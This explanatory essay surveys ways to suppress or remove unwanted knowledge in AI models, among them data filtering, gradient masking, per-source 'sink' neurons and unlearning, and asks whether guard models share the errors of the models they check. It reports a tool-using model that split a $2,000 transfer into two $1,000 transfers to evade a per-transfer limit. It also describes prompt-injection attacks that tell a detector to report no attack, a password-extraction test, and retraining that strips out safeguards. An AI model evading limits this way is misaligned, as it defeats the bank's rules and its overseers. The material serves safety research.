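In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000. Without the tool, the model refused and cited the limit. With the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive setting and tried to send the full $2,000 in the blocking setting. A safeguard that checked only the size of each transfer would have missed the two $1,000 transfers.

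On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking setting, and violations took effect in 41% of cases in the permissive setting. Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement stopped nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions. This doesn't follow, because the 41% comes from the setting with no enforcement.

It is also puzzling that the two figures differ, because the models ran without randomness and, according to the paper, received identical observations in both settings. The difference may come from how the runs were counted. The paper reports a sample of 100 for this comparison, which may combine 50 runs from each setting. If Llama broke the rules in 41 of 50 runs in each setting, its violation rate was 82%, but dividing the 41 completed violations by all 100 runs would give 41%. In that case, every attempt in the permissive setting succeeded.

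Blocking a transfer didn't change the model's tendency to attempt it. A bank that counted only completed violations would have recorded none for the blocked model. The study's rates probably don't apply to everyday use, because it covered one task and two fairly old models, and the researchers wrote the requests to provoke failures.

Removing knowledge wouldn't have helped here. The model needs to be able to transfer money because its job is to make legitimate transfers, and it could state the rule before breaking it.

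### Hosted models and public weights

The third premise is much stronger for some models than for others. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and every request passes through its safeguards. A filter can still make mistakes, but users can't switch it off, and the company can improve it after a failure. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the company can't recall the copies.

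Safeguards inside a published model are also easy to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested "circuit breakers" (unrelated to the earlier method of cutting connections between components), which train small added modules to push the activations for harmful text away from their original directions. The safeguard worked well at first on questions about hazardous biology, but it quickly wore off when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A business that trained such a model further on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

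The paper also quotes a 2023 explanation of this by Jain and colleagues. They found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a capability, so a little more fine-tuning can bring the capability back.

### What counts as solving the problem

Whether suppression leaves the root cause in place depends on what the problem was. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, suppressing an output doesn't address the objection. But Bogen and colleagues think the people involved often care mainly about what the system outputs. They cite a 2019 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice on the right to be forgotten, which required Google to hide certain search results from users in EU countries but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

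Suppression can be preferable to removal when the knowledge has legitimate uses. Knowing how a virus spreads between mammals can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. A developer can lift a filter for trusted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

Neither suppression nor removal controls what people do with an answer. A user may already have the recipe for a toxic molecule and need help with only one step. If that step is an ordinary chemical reaction, the model's explanation is harmless in itself and appears in many textbooks. Preventing this misuse by removal would mean deleting the textbook chemistry, and a filter would need information about what else the user had.

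A developer has the strongest reason to remove knowledge, rather than only suppress the outputs that draw on it, when the knowledge is dangerous, has few legitimate uses that the developer wants to support, and is in a model that anyone can download.

### Filtering the training data

The simplest fix is never to teach the model the dangerous material. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open-weight models, led the *Deep Ignorance* study with the UK's AI Security Institute. In a summary of the study, the group argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses.

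O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered the training data for every model except a baseline. The filter kept any document that contained fewer than two of about 6,000 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology, which let through more than 90% of documents without further checks. The "strong" version discarded the rest, 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the shorter final stage, the "weak" version used a small classifier to review such documents and keep the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

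The researchers tested the models on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On multiple choice, they did better than chance but clearly worse than the unfiltered model.

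The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but according to EleutherAI's summary, the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology, which took 17 hours on two high-end processors. The models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model had been before any such training. They estimate that this resistance is more than ten times that of earlier safeguards. Training on Wikipedia text, which had defeated the circuit breakers, had no effect. EleutherAI calls the models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-proof, because someone with enough good data could still teach them.

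Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did little better than chance on their own, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts, since they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breakers prevented this improvement, but further training combined with the abstracts defeated every set of safeguards.

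O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness matters less than it appears, because a person who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help. The weakness could even be useful for a hosted model, because a company could filter the training data and then connect the model to a database of dual-use papers only when serving trusted users.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect by training the models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to include errors. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false papers made them more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

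### Gathering knowledge in chosen neurons

Filtering training data requires accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser setting would flag fewer harmless documents but let more hazardous ones into the training data.

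Gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024, is designed to tolerate such mistakes. The developer reserves some neurons for the unwanted knowledge before training begins, arranges training so that the knowledge gathers there, and sets those neurons to zero at the end. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which also reserves some attention heads. It divides the training data into three groups:

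| Training examples | What the model uses | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as wanted | The network with the reserved weights at zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | All weights |

Neuron erasure often fails in an ordinary model because several neurons may support one answer and one neuron may serve several. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the network's functions apart. SGTM addresses both problems. It prevents examples labelled as unwanted from changing the network outside the neurons reserved for them, so the rest of the network has little opportunity to learn the material or develop a backup for it. The wanted examples train the rest of the network to work without the reserved neurons.

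Suppose neuron 1 had been the reserved one in the small network. Training on answer A could then have changed only neuron 1's weights, and A's row might have become (1.5, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). With h = (2, 1, 1), A's logit would still be 3. But zeroing neuron 1 would now reduce A's logit to 0 instead of 1, because neuron 2 would no longer contribute to it. B's logit would stay at 1, and A's probability would fall to 0.16 instead of 0.33.

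The unlabelled group makes the method tolerant of missing labels. Once the reserved neurons have begun to specialise, unlabelled examples of the unwanted material mostly activate and change those neurons too. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. They tested it on a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest model in this comparison was tiny by current standards.

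In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After zeroing these, they trained the model on a mix of biology and other articles, and measured how long it took to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

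| Method | Training steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removed biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The two filtered models are approximate reference models, since most of the biology was missing from their training data. The SGTM model took at least as long as they did to relearn biology, which is good evidence that SGTM removed the knowledge. Its small advantage over the first filtered model may mean little, because SGTM also made the model slightly worse at everything else. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, the later stages of relearning looked much the same.

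SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities. They expect the method to fail, like filtering, when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt. A single training run yields two models, so a developer could keep the complete one for trusted researchers and publish the one with the reserved weights set to zero.

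### A separate set of neurons for every source

SGTM requires the developer to choose one subject before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead describes models, called NULLs, that can be made to forget any of millions of sources.

In their main experiment, they trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward block had 500 shared neurons, which were active for every article, and 8,000 "sink" neurons. A random-number generator used each article's title to pick 100 of the sinks, and only those were active when the model trained on that article. Two articles therefore share an average of 1.25 sinks per block (100 × 100 / 8,000).

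Training sorts facts between the sinks and the shared neurons without anyone labelling them. If a single article gives the year in which a village bridge opened, both the shared neurons and the article's sinks begin to learn the date. But the shared neurons also change with all the other articles, which keeps disturbing what they have learned, whereas each sink is active for only about one article in 80. The sinks therefore learn the date first. Once the model can predict it, no error remains to train the shared neurons on it, and any trace in them fades. A fact that appears in many articles is constantly reinforced and settles in the shared neurons.

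To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. They compared the result with a model retrained without the article. In both models, facts found only in that article mostly disappeared, unless the models could infer them from other knowledge, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. Two common methods that change the weights after training damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

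The researchers also trained a model on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, giving the books their own sinks. With those sinks off, the model continued the opening words of the first book with a report of a city council meeting. When they trained it on part of the books, it relearned the rest at about the same rate as a model that had never seen the books. A model that had unlearned the books with NPO, one of the methods applied after training, recovered within ten steps.

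The results are impressive, but the method as tested only masks neurons. The generator always produces the same sinks from the same title, so anyone with the weights, the code and the title could switch them back on. An attacker able to retrain the model, as the relearning test assumes, would probably not need to.

According to the paper, a developer could instead permanently zero an article's sinks. That would remove the knowledge more securely, but with 6 million articles and these settings, about 75,000 articles share each sink. Zeroing the sinks for one article would do little harm to the others, but zeroing them for 100 unrelated articles would eliminate about 72% of all sinks. Permanent deletion at this scale would therefore need a much larger pool of sinks or occasional retraining.

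The developer must also define the sources before training. A request to remove one article is easy to fulfil if every article has its own sinks, but Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for requests that don't match a source. They have not tested models with more than 1 billion weights or checked whether the separation survives the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

### Removing knowledge after training

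None of these methods works on a model already trained in the usual way. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tried to remove knowledge from such a model and began by asking why earlier attempts were so easy to reverse.

Their explanation is that unlearning mostly damages general knowledge. Unlearning can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by removing that fact, but also by damaging the knowledge of what a capital is or that an answer should follow "is". In a small Llama model, an unlearning step aimed at the Paris fact disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself. Further training on any similar text then repairs the general knowledge, which also restores the specific fact. This would account for Deeb and Roger's finding that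 training on some unlearned facts restored others.

CIR tries to leave general knowledge alone. Training changes each weight by an amount proportional to the activation entering it multiplied by the error signal coming back through the network. Before computing this product, CIR removes the parts of the activation that are common to many texts. If a is the activation, m is the average direction over the texts (scaled to length 1), and p₁, p₂ and so on are the directions in which activations vary most, CIR computes

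a′ = a − (a·m) m

a″ = a′ − Σ (a′·pᵢ) pᵢ

and does the same with the error signal. Sondej and Yang removed 24 such directions from the activations and 36 from the error signals.

In the small network, suppose most inputs activate neurons 2 and 3 equally, so m points along (0, 1, 1). Removing this direction from h = (2, 1, 1) leaves (2, 0, 0). An ordinary step to make A less likely would lower all three weights in A's row, which would affect A for every input that activates neuron 2 or 3. The CIR step lowers only the weight from neuron 1, the neuron that distinguishes this input.

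The researchers also stopped unlearning as soon as the model's error on ordinary text rose by 0.1%. In 50 trial runs, further training could reverse only the unlearning done after this point. Deeb and Roger had allowed the error to rise by 5%.

Sondej and Yang ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test on CIR with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, using 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They report that the accuracy reduction remaining after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best earlier method for biology, and 30 times as large for cybersecurity. The abstract of another version with the same title gives factors of 30 and 6. These ratios are unstable because the earlier methods barely reduced accuracy, so a difference of half a percentage point in their results could double or halve the factor.

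In experiments to choose the settings, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining was 57% with circuit breakers and 37% with the best version of CIR. CIR did clearly better, but its accuracy was still above the 25% expected from guessing, so some knowledge may remain. The researchers suspect that the model guessed some answers, since the correct option was often the longest one.

Unlearning took less than three seconds of processor time per fact, so computation is not the main obstacle. Making a model safe in biology or cybersecurity would mean removing far more facts than the benchmark contains. Experts would have to write them all down, and publishing that collection would itself be dangerous.

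CIR also assumes that whatever is common to many texts is irrelevant to the target. This suits specific facts, which are rare, but not dispositions such as deceptiveness or seeking power, which texts of every kind contain examples of. Sondej and Yang leave dispositions to future work. Filtering the training data may face a similar difficulty, since EleutherAI notes that it seems to work for hazardous biology but not for toxic language. If a model breaks a bank's rules when it has a tool to do so, there may be no set of documents to filter out and no rare fact to erase.

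## Does adding another model fight fire with fire?

If nobody can remove an unwanted disposition from a model, a developer has to guard against it, often with a second AI model. Critics object that this uses one unreliable system to check another. The second model learned its task from examples, so it will make mistakes too, perhaps on the same cases. It also has to contain a good deal of information about whatever it blocks. The critics conclude that the developer has only moved the problem and now has two models to check.

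Karin Verspoor's *Nature* commentary *'Fighting fire with fire'* (2024) applies the phrase to a related case. Researchers used a second language model to group a first model's answers by meaning, which helps to catch made-up answers, and a third to judge how well this worked. Scimex's summary for journalists, *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, quotes her comment that such an evaluation "does seem circular, and might be biased". She was discussing how researchers test a method, whereas the objection to guards concerns systems in daily use.

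### Guards that make mistakes

Simon Willison, a software developer, made an early version of the objection in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022). He was writing about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a language model is processing. For example, a passage submitted for translation might include an instruction to ignore the task and write a threat instead. One proposed defence was to have another model check each text for such attacks.

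Willison's favourite counter-attack, by Marco Bueno, tells the main model what to write, then tells the detector to report that no attack took place. A detector that processes the attacker's text can therefore be attacked too. A detector that blocks any mention of prompt injection would also block harmless requests, such as one to translate Willison's own essay.

Willison compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it by marking everything the user types as plain text, which always works if done correctly. Nobody can give the same assurance about a language model, because nobody fully understands what it will do. He argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and tell others how to exploit it.

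Willison is right that a trained guard offers no guarantee. But a developer with no guaranteed defence must still choose between a guarded model and an unguarded one, and he accepts that a defence that works 95% of the time may be enough for some applications. Where a mistake would be dangerous, he suggests asking a person to approve the action, or not building the system.

Another reason to use a guard is that it may make fewer mistakes than the model it guards, partly because recognising a bad answer can be easier than avoiding one. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) told a customer-service chatbot to keep a password secret, then used a prompt that got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 replies. Checkers from the same generation of models approved about 18% of the replies that gave the password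 away and 95% of the safe ones. So a model can be a useful guard even if it is no more capable than the model it guards.

The advantage depends on the task. On a mathematics problem, the checkers in the same study approved 21% of the wrong answers and rejected 27% of the right ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistical correction can at most halve the amount of verified data needed.

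A guard also has a narrower task than a chatbot, which has to answer questions on every subject and follow its users' instructions. The guard only has to decide whether to allow something. Engineers can test those decisions against labelled examples and retrain the guard without touching the main model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for keeping a robot's safety checks separate from the model that plans its actions. It is a position paper and includes no experiment comparing the two designs.

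### When both models fail on the same case

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are bad and that a guard misses 5% of bad answers in tests. The share of all answers that are bad and still reach users is

share of answers that are bad × share of those that the guard misses

A million answers will include 10,000 bad ones. If the guard misses 5% of them, 500 will reach users, or 0.05% of all answers. But the 5% comes from a test set, and this model's bad answers may be harder to spot than the ones in the test. If the guard misses half of them, 5,000 will reach users, or 0.5%. The guard would still be worth having because it would halve the number of bad answers, but ten times as many would get through as the developer expected.

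A guard model will probably fail on some of the same requests as the model it checks. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will already refuse most of the plainly worded ones, so the harmful answers it does give will often be replies to requests that hide their purpose. The same disguise may work on a guard trained on similar text.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. If one model writes a program and similar models defend and test it, they may tend to overlook the same flaws that the first model tends to introduce. Kim, Chen and colleagues want a robot's guard to share no weights or training objective with the planning model, and as little training data as possible. But they acknowledge that this is hard to ensure when the guard is itself a large general-purpose model, because such models may share training data and design choices even when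 they come from different companies.

To measure the overlap, researchers have to allow for chance, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.1 = 0.82. If they actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean no more overlap than chance, and 1 would mean that they always fail together. The researchers' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers.

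They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A guard that judged this way would let through too many errors from models like itself.

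Using a guard from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of models, errors were more alike if the models shared a company or architecture, but more accurate models also had more similar errors regardless of company or architecture. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

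Later studies have found the same problem when several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel is really worth. If k is now the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the answer is

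n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

He had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, but that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

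Kohli's task was unusually difficult. The judges were wrong about a third of the time, and the "correct" label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors may have been reasonable disagreements. A safety system can also block an answer whenever any checker flags it, instead of following the majority, so that a bad answer gets through only if every checker misses it. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. That is much lower than the 32% error rate of a typical judge, but if their errors had been independent, it would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. Blocking at a single flag would also cause more false alarms.

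The closest evidence on guards comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as deleting a database. The tests included 560 actions that should have been blocked. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 fixed patterns.

| Safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected to be missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
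|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge missed about half of the actions that the other missed, the same proportion as in the pessimistic version of the example above. The rules and the judge failed almost independently. A guard's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of how much it added. A set of extra rules reduced the fixed rules' miss rate by a fifth, but any three of the judges together would have caught every additional action that the extra rules caught.

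The judges' errors probably overlap partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The rules also had an advantage because their developers had used most of the test cases to tune or revise them. On a separate set of cases from a field they weren't written for, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. Nobody in the study was trying to get round the safeguards.

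All these studies compare models doing the same task, but a guard has a different task from the model it guards. An accurate recipe for a toxin contains no factual error for the guard to repeat, and knowing the same chemistry may help the guard recognise the recipe. Shared misconceptions do more harm when the unwanted output is a false statement, because a guard trained on the same falsehood may approve it.

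Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers give some direct evidence about forbidden content. Without the classifiers, 86% of the automatically generated attacks succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. So the classifiers missed about one in twenty of the attacks that the model's own training had failed to stop. At that rate, the 1% of bad answers in the example would fall to about 0.05%, as the developer expected. But the model failed on most of these attacks, so the result is weak evidence about the rarer failures of a model that usually refuses.

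### Adding more checkers

Watts and Sokol propose having n checkers vote independently on each answer a language model writes. If at least k approve, the user receives the answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one and the checkers vote again. The checkers can be copies of one model because language models' outputs are partly random, so the copies don't always vote alike.

If each checker approves a particular kind of answer with probability a, the chance that such an answer passes is

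p = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. In the mathematics test, the model GPT-4o-mini solved a problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 20.6% of the wrong answers and 72.9% of the right ones. With six checkers and three approvals needed, a wrong answer would pass about 10.6% of the time and a right one 95%. Of every 100 attempts, about 6.6 wrong answers and 36.1 right ones would pass, so about 15% of the answers that users received would be wrong.

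In the experiment, 15.6% of 1,000 approved answers were wrong, close to the predicted 15.5%. In the password test, the share of replies that revealed the password fell from 22% to 3.2%, compared with a predicted 2.2%. The paper says that four of the six checkers had to approve, but with that threshold its formula gives failure rates of only about 3.7% and 0.4%. The paper's stated predictions match a threshold of three.

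The checkers produced this large improvement even though they were no more capable than the model they were checking. However, each approved answer to the mathematics problem cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checkers rises. For the mathematics problem, a simple calculation that treats all wrong answers alike suggests that each tenfold reduction in the failure rate would cost an extra 3.8 times the price of an unchecked answer. But some wrong answers are more convincing than others, and all the checkers are more likely to approve those. When Watts and Sokol allowed for this, the extra cost rose to 9.9 times the price. They also estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times the price, but this extrapolates far beyond their data, which consist of 100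 answers to a single problem.

The proof also requires that the checkers approve some safe answer more often than every unsafe one. Suppose instead that each checker approves a particular bad answer 90% of the time and the best good answer only 70% of the time. If the model produces them equally often, a single checker passes about 1.3 bad answers for every good one. If ten checkers must all approve, the bad answer has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 chance of passing and the good one a 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03 chance, so about 12 bad answers pass for every good one. Adding checkers therefore makes the result worse when they share a serious blind spot. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully rule this out, because a language model can produce far too many answers to test. Checkers from different companies might help, but the studies of correlated errors suggest they would still share some blind spots.

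### A filter has to know Spider-Man

The objection about knowledge applies even if the guard makes no mistakes. A company might remove every picture of Spider-Man from its image generator's training data, then add an output filter in case the generator draws him anyway. Bogen and colleagues point out that the filter must be able to identify Spider-Man and probably learned to do so from pictures of him. The system as a whole therefore still contains the knowledge, even if the generator doesn't.

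Someone who objects to a company using their pictures at all would also object to the filter, because it uses them too. A company may also have to collect or create dangerous material to train a guard model. For example, Anthropic trained its classifiers on harmful answers written by a model without safety training.

One reply is that recognising something takes less knowledge than producing it. A classifier that outputs only a probability can't draw Spider-Man, and a keyword rule needs only his name. If the aim is to stop people from obtaining pictures of him, it matters little that the filter can recognise them. The reply is weaker for guards built from large language models, since these may be able to write the material they block. The developer then has a second set of weights to protect from theft. A filter with less knowledge would do less harm if stolen but would tend to be less precise.

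Probes, the guards that need the least computation, depend even more directly on the knowledge that removal is meant to eliminate. A probe reads the guarded model's activations and can detect a forbidden subject only if they contain information about it. If a developer removed that information from the model, the probe could no longer detect the subject.

### Who checks the checker

A guard model can make mistakes too, and adding a second guard to check it would raise the same problem again. In practice, people compare the guard's decisions with labels they trust. Kohli's labels came from 100 people per item. For one set of actions in Yang's study, an independent annotator relabelled all 224 original cases, and the researchers discarded the 31 on which the labels disagreed.

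Testing a guard is feasible because a person can check thousands of its yes-or-no decisions against an answer key more easily than they can assess everything a chatbot might write. But measuring rare mistakes takes a lot of data. If a guard misses one bad answer in a thousand, a tester needs about 10,000 bad answers to expect ten misses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging, and they recommend calibrating every pairing of judge and model against verified answers. This weakens the argument that engineers can handle a guard separately from the model it guards. They can update the guard alone, but they have to test it with that model, and again when the model changes.

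Human labels also work only where people can tell good outputs from bad. Goel and colleagues warn that as models become more capable, their mistakes will be harder for people to spot, and people may rely more on other models to find them. If those models also make increasingly similar mistakes, agreement between them will become less reliable while people depend on it more.

### Which methods the criticism reaches

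The criticism applies most clearly to trained classifiers, guard models and probes, which all make a learned judgement about each request or answer. It also applies to some added layers, such as embedding corruption, which acts only on prompts a classifier has flagged.

The criticism does not apply to fixed masks, such as a rule that forbids the word "gorilla", because they involve no second model and no judgement that an attacker could influence. It does not apply to neuron erasure either, because once a developer has set the chosen weights to zero, the change is always in effect. A projection such as LEACE is a formula computed from labelled examples and applied in the same way to every input.

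The exceptions are methods in which another model helps to choose the target. OrthoEraser uses a separate network to find the features it suppresses, and a method for muting neurons in language models used near-copies written by BERT to identify which neurons to spare. Even removal can depend on a second model: one version of the training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep. If the selecting model is used only before release, users can't manipulate its choice. But its mistakes are harder to correct afterwards, since a dangerous document that the filter missed has already influenced the weights.

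Combining different kinds of methods doesn't guarantee that they'll fail independently either. Goel and colleagues cite research that found unlearning, which its designers intended as an additional safeguard, worked much like refusal training.

Avoiding a second model doesn't by itself make a method better, because fixed rules can't account for situations they weren't written for. Kim, Chen and colleagues point out that a filter enforcing physical limits on a robot's movements can prevent collisions but can't infer that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. They propose using both a model and fixed rules. In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A model recognises the danger, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model's judgement then keeps the pan at least a metre from the child.
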